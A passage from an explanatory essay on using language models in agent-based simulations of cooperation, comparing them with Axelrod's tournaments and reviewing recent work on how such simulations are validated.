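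This makes language models poor evidence about how reciprocity first arises. Axelrod's genetic algorithm began with random strings, and most runs still produced something like Tit for Tat. Language models start with the idea, so they are closer to the entrants in Axelrod's second tournament, who had all read about Tit for Tat's first victory before writing their programs.

### Does realism solve the problem of validation?

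Language models seem to offer the realism that Axelrod's critics found missing. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language models to represent human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective tests, such as whether the researchers, paid judges or another language model rated the agents as believable. None adequately tested how sensitive its results were to its assumptions, and most reported only one run.

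Comparisons with real data also often tested the wrong thing. Researchers might simulate social media to find out how a new algorithm would affect arguments between users, but then check whether the agents' posts resembled real ones instead of whether the agents responded to one another when and how real users do.

Larooij and Törnberg describe two reasons to trust an agent-based model. It can match a real case closely, or it can be so simple that readers see how its mechanism works and recognise it elsewhere. They quote Axelrod in support of the second. Using language models as agents makes the first hard to achieve, because it is hard to show that an agent acts like the person it represents. The second is even harder, because nobody fully understands why a language model gives a particular answer. Language models would not satisfy a KIDS modeller either, because KIDS modellers want detail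 based on evidence about the case. A language model adds billions of parameters, none of which the modeller chose using such evidence.

*Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is more hopeful. It identifies five problems it considers solvable, recommends richer prompts and further training on social science data, and argues that researchers can already use such simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. This use is modest, and reasonable if an experiment with people follows. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats the method's value as an open question and notes concerns that language models behave too much alike. Lack of variety would be a particular problem in an evolutionary simulation, since selection can only act on existing differences.

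Much of this criticism does not apply when researchers want to learn about language models themselves. Vallinder and Hughes say they wanted to anticipate what may happen when many AI agents act on behalf of users, not to model people. The agents in their experiment are examples of what they are studying, so replacing them with Tit for Tat would defeat the purpose. The researchers still have to show that deployed agents would face similar incentives and receive similar instructions, and repeat the tests when a new model appears.

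Having language models write their strategies in advance preserves some of the advantages of a simple model. Willis and colleagues could read each program, correct its bugs and run it again under different conditions. They could not explain why GPT-4o had written a particular strategy, but Axelrod was able to find out why some strategies won without explaining why people had submitted them.
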